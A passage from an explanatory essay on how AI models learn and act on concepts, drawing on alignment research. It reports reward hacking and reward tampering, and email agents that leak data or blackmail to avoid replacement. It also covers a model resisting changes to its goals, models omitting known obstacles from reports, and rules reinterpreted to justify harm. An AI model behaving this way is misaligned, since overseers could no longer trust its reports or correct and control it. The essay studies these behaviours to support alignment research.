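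Some systems also search for reward directly. For example, a program might generate 50 responses and return the one its reward model scores highest. Turner's claim was mainly about policy-gradient training, in which the model doesn't search this way.

In a later post, TurnTrout withdraws one of the original arguments, that an agent couldn't learn to pursue reward early in training because it would not yet know about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. TurnTrout now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate stories about AI systems that seek reward.

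In the same post, Turner answers people who think reward hacking has refuted the essay. Models often earn reward in unintended ways, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

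That result is good evidence that the tested model rarely tampered with its reward, but it doesn't rule out that the model chose ordinary actions because it expected them to score well. Turner acknowledges that we lack reliable tests for this. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" to mean doing well. The line between gaming and tampering can also be unclear. If a model has to make a program run faster and rewrites the timer to show zero, it has both gamed the task and interfered with the measurement that determines its score.

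Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser without deliberate encouragement. The prediction fails if a trained model chooses to get reward without completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal. The test is useful because it separates reward from task completion, which occurred together in training.

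### Giving the model the missing information

We can similarly tell an error from a different concept by giving the model information it may have missed. A model that made an error should then change its response, while a model with a different concept should not. If the CoinRun agent pursues coins but failed to detect one, making the coin larger and brighter should lead the agent to it. If the agent pursues the wall, it should run past the bright coin too.

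The information has to be in a form that the model can use. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process those signals before it can act on the information. A kimu that walks up to a red flag among the snorf may never have learned what a snorf looks like. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the coloured spheres, the agent kept following a bad partner although it could observe the penalties. That suggests it had learned to follow partners, but it may also never have learned to use penalties as a guide.

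We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose we at first think that error and a different concept are equally likely explanations for why the sales summary didn't mention the missing third file. We tell the model that the file is missing and ask for the summary again. Suppose a mistaken model would now mention the gap 80 per cent of the time, and a model with a different concept only 10 per cent of the time.

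| How often a mistaken model uses the information | If the new summary mentions the gap | If it is still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 to 1 for error | 4.5 to 1 for a different concept |
| 20% | 2 to 1 for error | 1.1 to 1 for a different concept |

In the second row, the model usually fails to absorb the information we gave it, so its continued silence provides almost no evidence. The developer should first check that the model can use the information, for instance by asking it which files it has.

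It also matters whether we give the model information about the case ("The third file is missing") or an instruction ("Always report missing files"), because a model with a different concept could follow the instruction without changing its view of what counts as failing to do the task. The added instructions in Codex are closer to the second kind, so the drop in omissions doesn't show that OpenAI's models had been mistaken about their files. OpenAI describes the obstacles as "known", which suggests that they had not. But a model that knows about the gap and stays silent doesn't necessarily have a different concept either. If asked, it might agree that leaving out a quarter of the year counts as failing to do the task, and still not mention the gap in the summary.

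## Whether understanding a concept leads a model to act on it

A model that calls the missing quarter a failure when asked, but doesn't mention it in the summary, seems to understand the concept in one sense and not in another. "Understanding" covers at least four abilities, and each needs its own test. For "admits when it could not do the task", the tests could be:

- **Defining:** the model explains what the phrase means.
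- **Sorting:** the model reads a list of files and somebody else's summary, and judges whether the summary admits the gap.
- **Producing:** the model writes, on request, a report that admits a gap.
- **Choosing:** the model gets the files and an ordinary request for a summary, with no mention of candour, and tells the user that a file is missing.

The developer mainly cares about choosing, which is also the best evidence about the learned extension M. The instructions that OpenAI added to Codex tell the model what to include, so they shift the task from choosing towards producing.

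None of these abilities guarantees another. Many honest people can't define honesty, and a con artist may be able to define it very well. Brown and Young's maze agents consistently chose crosses but could not define anything. An old dispute about whether an intelligent machine would misunderstand human happiness is hard to follow partly because the two sides were often talking about different abilities.

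### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed a way to build machines that love people. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the resulting recogniser into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The recogniser would do the job that a reward model does now.

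The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any person and that molecular pictures would not fool. He thought it was unfair to assume a version of his idea so poor that it missed distinctions "trivial to current humans".

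Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answered that reply with an argument that we can set out in six steps:

1. Telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can detect that a molecular face differs from a human one. It still has to settle whether the difference stops the molecular face from counting as a smile.
2. The training labels fit either answer. If the positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car, the labels leave molecular faces open.
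3. Which concept the machine learns therefore depends on how it generalises.
4. Which concept is correct depends on what people want. Hibbard excludes molecular faces because he doesn't want his machine to make them. Somebody sorting paintings would happily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.
5. New technology creates cases that turn on considerations which never affected the original labels. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not tell a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder.
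6. So developers cannot convey the boundary they want through labelled examples alone.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about a neural network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. It did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs, because the researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and the scenes without tanks on sunny days. (Yudkowsky never found the story's source and calls it a parable.) Hibbard's recogniser could likewise pass an accuracy test on human faces and still have the wrong concept.

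Steps 2 and 3 show only that a machine could learn the wrong concept, not that it would. A machine that generalised as people do would classify the molecular faces correctly. In his reply, Hibbard is in effect betting that a very capable machine would generalise this way.

The essay ends with a separate argument that doesn't depend on this bet. Suppose Hibbard succeeds, and the machine's concept covers exactly the human expressions he would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies. The recogniser would be correct to classify these as smiles, but smiles were a proxy for happiness, so a more accurate recogniser of smiles would not help.

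In 2004 Hibbard amended the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would mass-produce whatever it classified as people expressing agreement. That objection is weaker than the one about smiles, because it depends on the machine gaining the power to fake agreement before anybody corrects its definition.

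### What language models added

Language models seem to get Hibbard's example right. Critics of the essay point out that a chatbot asked about molecular smiley faces does not mistake them for what people want. It learned this from a vast amount of human writing, not from a few labelled photographs, so step 6 could still be true if read narrowly. But Yudkowsky called the real problem one of communication, and made the broader claim that no training data available during a machine's "childhood" could fully convey boundaries such as that of "good". Models that handle everyday borderline cases well are evidence against that claim, though not against every part of it, because nobody can yet check how they would handle the moral questions that future technology will raise.

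The critics' case is stronger when they add that models also act on these concepts. A language model connected to a robot can turn "I spilled something" into a plan to find a sponge. If a model agrees to a shutdown, a programmer can connect that answer to a command that switches the model off. On this view, training on human writing teaches a model both what people mean and how they act on it, so there is no particular reason to expect a model to learn one without the other.

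Yudkowsky's defenders answer that understanding a category is different from pursuing it. Any capable system would learn what people mean by "happy", whatever its own goal, because that helps it predict them. A model rewarded for answers that raters like would condemn molecular smiley faces whether or not it would make them if it could. One comparison is with a captured alien who learns to play an obedient servant on stage. The audience can't tell from her performance what she plans to do afterward.

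The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the alien had plans before she learned her lines, while a language model gets whatever goals it has from training. But a model can understand a concept and fail to act on it without having a secret plan. The CoinRun agent presumably had no such plan, and it still ran past the coin. We need to know whether the concept a model uses to answer questions also guides its choices, and talking with the model about those choices may be a poor test.

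### Text about an event and the event itself

In one example, a user types "I need to shut you down to adjust your goals. Is that OK?" and a language model agrees. Some people took this to show corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth, in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023), objects that nobody in the example tried to shut anything down. A user who wanted to do that would press a reset button or stop the program. Wentworth uses "symbol-referent confusion" for the mistake of treating the model's response to a sentence about a shutdown as a response to the shutdown itself.

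Wentworth makes the same objection to people who regard the model as simulating a character. If the simulated assistant promises not to resist, a reader who concludes that it would not resist is relying on the character's claim about itself. A better test would have a narrator describe the user reaching for the switch, and then ask the model to narrate what the assistant does.

For an agent that plans in text and carries out its plans by running code, Wentworth proposes a more direct experiment:

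1. Give the agent a goal, let it work for a while and pause it.
2. Find the place where the agent normally receives descriptions of what is happening around it, and write there that the user is trying to shut it down.
3. Let it continue, and see whether it forms a plan that allows the shutdown and then carries that plan out.

Wentworth expected such an experiment to produce evidence of corrigibility. But that evidence would apply only to the agent tested, and it would not cover the most worrying failures, which don't show in a system's visible behaviour.

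The distinction between doing something and describing it works differently for candour, because writing text can itself be the behaviour. If a model writes "the third file is missing" in its summary, it has told the user, as the developer wanted. But if a developer asks "Would you tell a user about a missing file?", the model's answer only describes that behaviour. An evaluator therefore has to decide, for each property, whether a piece of text is the behaviour or only describes it.

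What people and models say can still be informative. A reviewer of Wentworth's post notes that people sensibly write "Met John. Chemist." in a diary without recording that a man claimed to be a chemist called John. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus had resisted an attempt to change its goals. The reviewer gave two models a description of that experiment with the model's name removed and asked what the unnamed model would do. Claude 3 Opus correctly predicted more harmful responses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly predicted that the model would stay safe. Two answers prove very little, but comparing models' predictions with their behavior is the right way to find out how far to trust what they say.

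### When a correct definition is good evidence

Teachers routinely infer from a few good answers that a student has understood a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out when that inference is justified in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have, including misunderstandings.

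A keystone set K is then a minimal set of strings in X such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in K, then f = f*.

In other words, a person who gets everything in K right must have the right concept. Suppose everyone thinks a haiku has either lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct concept), lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines. We can then find out who is right by asking just one question, whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku. Only people with the correct concept will say no.

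Now suppose a model counts the syllables in the first two lines and ignores the third. It also rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but it would accept one with lines of 5, 7 and 9. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend. The model's interpretation f agrees with f* on all of K, but f ≠ f*. Each case that the model gets wrong is a potemkin. A test designed for people is valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. This is the problem of underdetermination again, which exams for people avoid because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways.

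The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

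| Task, after a correct definition | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The middle column exaggerates how often the models classified wrongly. A model that guessed would get half of those questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make chance performance equal 1. Critics complain that this makes the results look worse and harder to interpret. The complaint is fair, since a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models were wrong more often than right. But some critics have also halved the other two figures, although the researchers did not say they had doubled those.

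In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write lines that followed it, then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

Critics also deny that a definition is a keystone for people, because students memorise definitions that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by counting a model as passing the keystone only if it also classified some examples correctly. Performance on ten further questions about the concept improved only modestly. If the standard was ten correct answers out of ten, a model that got 95 per cent of questions right would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time.

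The study gives no failure rate for people. The researchers describe mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is fairly convincing. But we don't know how often people who can define "sunk cost fallacy" would misclassify the online forum posts used as examples. The results show that a correct definition did not reliably predict correct use in these models, but they give less support to the claim that the models differ from people.

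### Newer models

Those seven models are now old. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In one test, a model generated an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it fit the concept. Average agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.67 when the model had to generate something that was not an example.

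The 2025 study had included a similar check, and some models were very inconsistent. With the doubling undone, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2 per cent. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress, but it no longer looks typical for a model to be grossly inconsistent about its own examples.

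A model can be consistent and still be wrong, though. If it had a stable but wrong idea of a haiku, it would approve all its own bad haikus. Using a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed, Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models repeated more of the errors. They compared only ten models, so this may reflect some other difference between the models.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, separated the abilities more cleanly. They showed a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model had to write the rule as a short program, judge the words one at a time, or list all the words that qualified. They scored each result by F1, which is twice the number of correct items divided by the sum of the items chosen and the items that qualify. If four words qualify and a model lists three words,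 two of which qualify, its score is 4/7, or 0.57.

The open model Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.999 for writing the rule, 0.761 for judging and only 0.475 for listing. The model could evidently state the rule, so its poor lists did not come from not knowing it. Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the word task and on a harder task with computer programs. In the harder task, the model either judged whether a program was correct or wrote tests that should accept correct programs and reject faulty ones.

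| Model | Judging words | Listing words | Judging programs | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.867 | 0.558 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.477 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.924 | 0.650 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.864 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap on the word lists, presumably because the model could apply the rule to each word in turn before answering. On the tests, reasoning helped Claude a great deal but did not help GPT-5.1. The tests failed mostly by rejecting correct programs. Chen and colleagues examined why Qwen's tests did this and found that the model usually picked sensible inputs but worked out the wrong answers for them.

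Developers increasingly use such tests as graders, so this weakness can create a gap between S and G. A model may be able to identify a correct program and still write a grader that penalises it.

Puzzles remain harder when the model has to work out the concept for itself, at least for open models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which groups its puzzles by concepts such as "above and below", reports a best overall accuracy of 63 per cent, from Qwen3.5-27B. Models often failed to apply a rule consistently from one test case to the next, so one correct answer was limited evidence that the next would be correct, even within a single concept.

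### From knowing to choosing

A model may also fail to use what it knows when the question doesn't ask for it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what a person in a story knows or believes with applied questions that depend on that knowledge, such as what the person will do. On one set of stories, a Llama model answered 99.4 per cent of the direct questions correctly but only 27.5 per cent of the applied ones. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, where it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third a Qwen model did better on the applied questions.

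*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models endorse with the advice they give, using 4,941 everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, the model first rated whether advice should encourage each of ten broad values, such as security and achievement. It then advised the user, and another language model labelled the values the advice supported.

On a sample of 500 dilemmas, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement between the two, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the score for GPT-4o and two small open models, and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Evidently, telling a model to think about its values does not guarantee that its advice will follow them.

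The scores probably overstate the gap, because they count a value as neutral if the advice never mentions it. A model that endorses five values in the questionnaire and then mentions only two in its advice loses points, though a sensible adviser might do the same. Still, the advice is what the user receives, so including it tests the model's choices better than the questionnaire alone.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models navigated small grid worlds described in text. Researchers estimated the models' beliefs both by asking the models and by reading their internal activity. These estimates often reflected the state of the world and the value of actions more reliably than the models' behavior did. Some failures therefore seem to arise between having the information and acting on it, although the researchers say that their measurements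 can't identify the cause of any particular failure. A model that knows about a missing file could fail to mention it for a similar reason.

In the dispute over smiling faces, Hibbard's reply and Yudkowsky's six steps were both about sorting cases. Language models have largely borne out Hibbard's reply for everyday cases such as molecular smiley faces, which counts against the broad version of Yudkowsky's argument. The final argument, in which the machine recognises smiles perfectly and manufactures them, is about what the machine chooses to do. A chatbot's correct answer about smiley faces doesn't affect that argument, and neither does its agreement to a shutdown, which shows only that it can produce the right sentence.

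The critics have better evidence when a model's text controls a robot or a computer, because the model then has to choose what to do. The advice experiment, the grid worlds and OpenAI's unreported obstacles all involve choices, and in all three, what a model knew or endorsed did not reliably predict what it did. The potemkin results and the word lists concern defining, sorting and producing, so they can't show that a model grasps a concept but fails to pursue it.

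## How label names and specification text affect what is learned

The words "admits when it could not do the task" do not directly affect a reward update, but a pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about people admitting failure. If the developer puts the words in a prompt or in training documents, the model can use their meaning as well as the pattern of rewarded cases.

That could help with underdetermination, because text can change the starting odds between two properties that fit every training case equally well.

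### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

The early evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a user puts labelled examples in the prompt and the model labels a new case without a change to its weights. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 examples at a time, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by a further 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The models had evidently used the examples to identify the available labels, and then relied on what those labels mean.

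Flipped labels can show whether a model will follow a rule that contradicts a label's name, which random labels can't do because they contain no rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped every label, so that good reviews counted as "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, far below chance, so it had mostly adopted the flipped rule. Smaller models kept to the usual meanings or fell to about chance.

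When the labels were "foo" and "bar", by contrast, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Training models to follow instructions made them better at learning these labels, but it also made them rely more on the ordinary meanings of labels. When labels were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31 per cent, while that of its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

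A small calculation reconciles the random and flipped results. Suppose a model starts out thinking it 1,000 times as likely that "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings as that they are swapped, and expects one label in ten to be a mistake either way. Each flipped example shifts the odds towards the swap by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three of them leave the usual meaning slightly ahead, at 1,000 to 729, and a fourth puts the swap ahead by more than 6 to 1. Random labels agree with the usual meaning about half the time, so their effects roughly cancel and the name wins. (Real models needn't follow Bayes' rule, and a small model may fail to flip simply because it can't pick up the pattern.)

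Later studies found that label names still influence a model's answers when the examples in its prompt contradict their usual meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled film reviews in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of new reviews correctly. With eight flipped ones, its answers matched the true labels 47.4 per cent of the time and the flipped labels 52.6 per cent, both close to chance.

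Krishna Kumar's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence of anything because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. Wei and colleagues gave their models 16 examples of each class, so Krishna Kumar's models might have learned the reversed labels with more examples.

These labels were in the prompt. In reward training, a model usually isn't shown a label, so the more relevant experiments supply the text in some other way.

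### Reading the specification first

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that discuss what the models' specification requires and why. (This is not the Li of the emergent misalignment study.) They did this before fine-tuning, in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the later shaping of behaviour.

In the simplest experiment, the fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences might reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

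The first model then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Midtraining without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. Each model's midtraining text had stated which property the cheese conversations illustrated, and training on those conversations strengthened that property well beyond cheese.

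Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. The specification explained why fear of termination can undermine good judgement, and the fine-tuning used only short conversations. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. The comparison method, based on a technique called deliberative alignment, used fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the midtraining documents. With that method, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.

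Neither stage came close to these results alone. The documents totaled only 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and for Qwen2.5-32B they let fine-tuning reach similar results with about a fortieth of the conversations. Their advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, the comparison method did as well with up to 80,000 reasoning conversations, but both methods were then near zero, so the test could no longer show a difference between them.

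The cheese experiment is better evidence that text can settle an ambiguity, because the fine-tuning was identical and only the explanation differed. The email experiment shows a larger practical benefit, but its specification directly covered self-preservation, which the test measures.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

A specification can list what a model should do or explain why. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons behind each rule, and one added subrules of about the same length as the reasons. All three used the same amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data, so the version with reasons did not benefit from more data.

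Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also counted "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is a mistake about which cases a rule covers. For example, a rule against harming the company's mission might seem to permit blackmail if the mission depends on the model's survival. A subrule can exclude that case if its writer thought of it, but explaining the reason for the rule may also exclude cases nobody thought of. The figures fit this account, but they cover only two related models and one family of tests.

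Reasons also helped when they came in the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declines to do something unethical. Harmful behaviour on similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers prompted for responses that discussed the ethics of the choice, then trained on those, it fell to about 3 per cent. The assistant took the right action in both sets, so the actions alone can't account for the difference. (The second set may also have been better written in other ways.)

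Giving reasons for a rule may also keep a model from applying it too widely. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported trying to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each training example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches a model to always do Y. Its best results came from a document that also explained when not to follow a trait, though the team didn't test the effect of that explanation separately.

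### OpenAI's weaker result

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found much less. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in tempting situations and another on as many documents about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training.

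One of the three models had read documents about good AIs, one had read documents about bad AIs, and one had read neither. They scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the gap was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. On most of the chat tests, the first two models did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. The average scores on the agent tests didn't differ significantly.

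The two studies differ in nearly everything that might matter:

| | Li and colleagues | Korbak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of the model's specification and the reasons for it | Fictional papers, news reports and stories about AIs facing a choice |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | About 340 million tokens per version |
| Later training | Conversations that show the specified behaviour | Mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training |
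| Main tests | An email agent threatened with replacement | Questions, varied chats, hidden rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks |

A plausible explanation for OpenAI's weaker result is that it never followed the documents with training on examples of the behaviour they described. The amount of text can't explain the result, since OpenAI used about eight times as much. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did little for the email agent. The Google DeepMind team had the same problem with its early midtrained models, which could list the traits they had read about but did not reliably show them in conversation.

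Kutasov and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's name for its specification) and stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small amount of general chat training, and the rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. So documents can have a large effect without many examples of the specified behaviour. The stories were openly fictional, so fiction itself isn't the problem either, although Anthropic's documents also described Claude by name.

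Reasoning training may have removed the effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through reinforcement learning, but they were rewarding harmlessness. OpenAI rewarded correct answers, which did not specifically reinforce what the model had learned from the documents.

The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement too. OpenAI's chat tests included a blackmail scenario similar to the tests in the other two studies, and in that scenario the documents about good AIs did produce better behaviour than those about bad ones. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train models on the same documents, apply both kinds of later training, and run the same tests on all of them, which none of these studies did.

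### When a few examples contradict the text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the later training more systematically. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about qualifications and fair turns, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice of crew.

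In tests where the motives conflict, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after reading about the charter, and chose profit 92 per cent of the time after reading about profit. This confirms the cheese result with a larger model and a more complicated property.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's share of charter choices fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and the profit model's share of profit choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent. The charter documents contained 190 million tokens.

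Baines and colleagues call this surprising, and it is, relative to the volume of text. But the other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well, so only these 164 could distinguish them, and all 164 favoured profit. If each was just 10 per cent more probable under the profit motive than under the charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.1^164, or about 6 million. A learner that weighed the evidence properly might well come to favour the profit motive too.

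This sensitivity to rare examples is useful when the examples are right. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels made the agent pursue the wrong goal much less often. The sensitivity is dangerous when the examples come from a faulty grader, such as the one in the earlier calculation, which was wrong on 3 per cent of cases. If a smooth report and a candid one differed only in those cases, and the grader always scored the smooth one higher, the model might learn the wrong property despite a well-written specification.

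In conversation, the retrained charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Replacing the supervised examples with reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect, even though the reward didn't favour either motive. In a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. Models that did reason sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

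Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the missing sales file, a case that a specification could describe even though no training job included it. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that used only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing an AI applying them. In a second setting, which used an invented programming language, models followed the rules that the fine-tuning examples did not show less often as fine-tuning continued.

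Text can extend a property to cases without examples, but it did so unreliably in these experiments. Most conditions had a single training run, and both settings were artificial. The researchers copied published methods and expect the leading companies to have better ones.

### Training prompts and the meaning of their words

Developers can also put the words into the training prompt. One method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. Rewarding a model for cheating when the prompt asks it to cheat gives it less reason to cheat unprompted, and developers hope it will then cheat only when given the instruction.

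The meaning of the instruction explains only part of its effect. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, recount earlier findings that meaningless prompts work poorly, but that using any fixed prompt in training provides part of the benefit.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, separated the effect of a label's name from the effect of its specification text by adding a new word to a model's vocabulary. The word began with no meaning, and midtraining documents then described it as a special mode in which AIs may behave badly. They fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice under prompts that used the word, then tested it without the word. The model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents.

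Control documents gave the word a harmless meaning, such as a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking. These reduced risky advice by about 9 points on average, while the documents about bad behaviour reduced it by about 31. Under reinforcement learning, the harmless meanings did not contain the behaviour at all. This is good evidence that the meaning of a word can affect what a model learns from examples, because the documents were the word's only source of meaning. However, the method worked less consistently in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well in most comparisons.

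The new word's effect also extended to phrases the researchers had not intended it to cover. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the new word, raised risky advice from 21 to 51 per cent, and "sandbox mode" raised it to 38 per cent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had trained on insecure code under a prompt calling it malicious and evil. The model behaved well by default, but the prompt "You write secure code" brought back some of the misalignment. The model was evidently responding to the mention of code and not to the meaning of the sentence.

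### Naming reward hacking or naming the hack

A training prompt can name a property ("reward hacking") or a particular instance of it ("write the expected answers into your program"). *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) compares the two. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 93 programming problems and put an error into one test of each, so that a correct program could not pass. The model could see all the tests, so it could still earn the reward by hard-coding the expected answers.

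The general prompt asked the model to reward hack to help developers find weak spots in their training tasks, without specifying how to hack. The specific prompt told the model to hard-code the answers. After training, the researchers tested the models on held-out problems without these prompts. The model trained with the best general prompt still hacked about 50 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the specific prompt about 0 per cent.

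*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result for two smaller Qwen models, which nearly always exploited a loophole when a training prompt pointed to it and almost never did after the researchers removed the prompt.

The 50 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on only ten held-out problems and few repetitions. At one learning rate, the average for the general prompt fell because hacking dropped to zero in one of two runs, which the researchers could not explain. An average of 50 per cent could therefore come from two runs with very different results.

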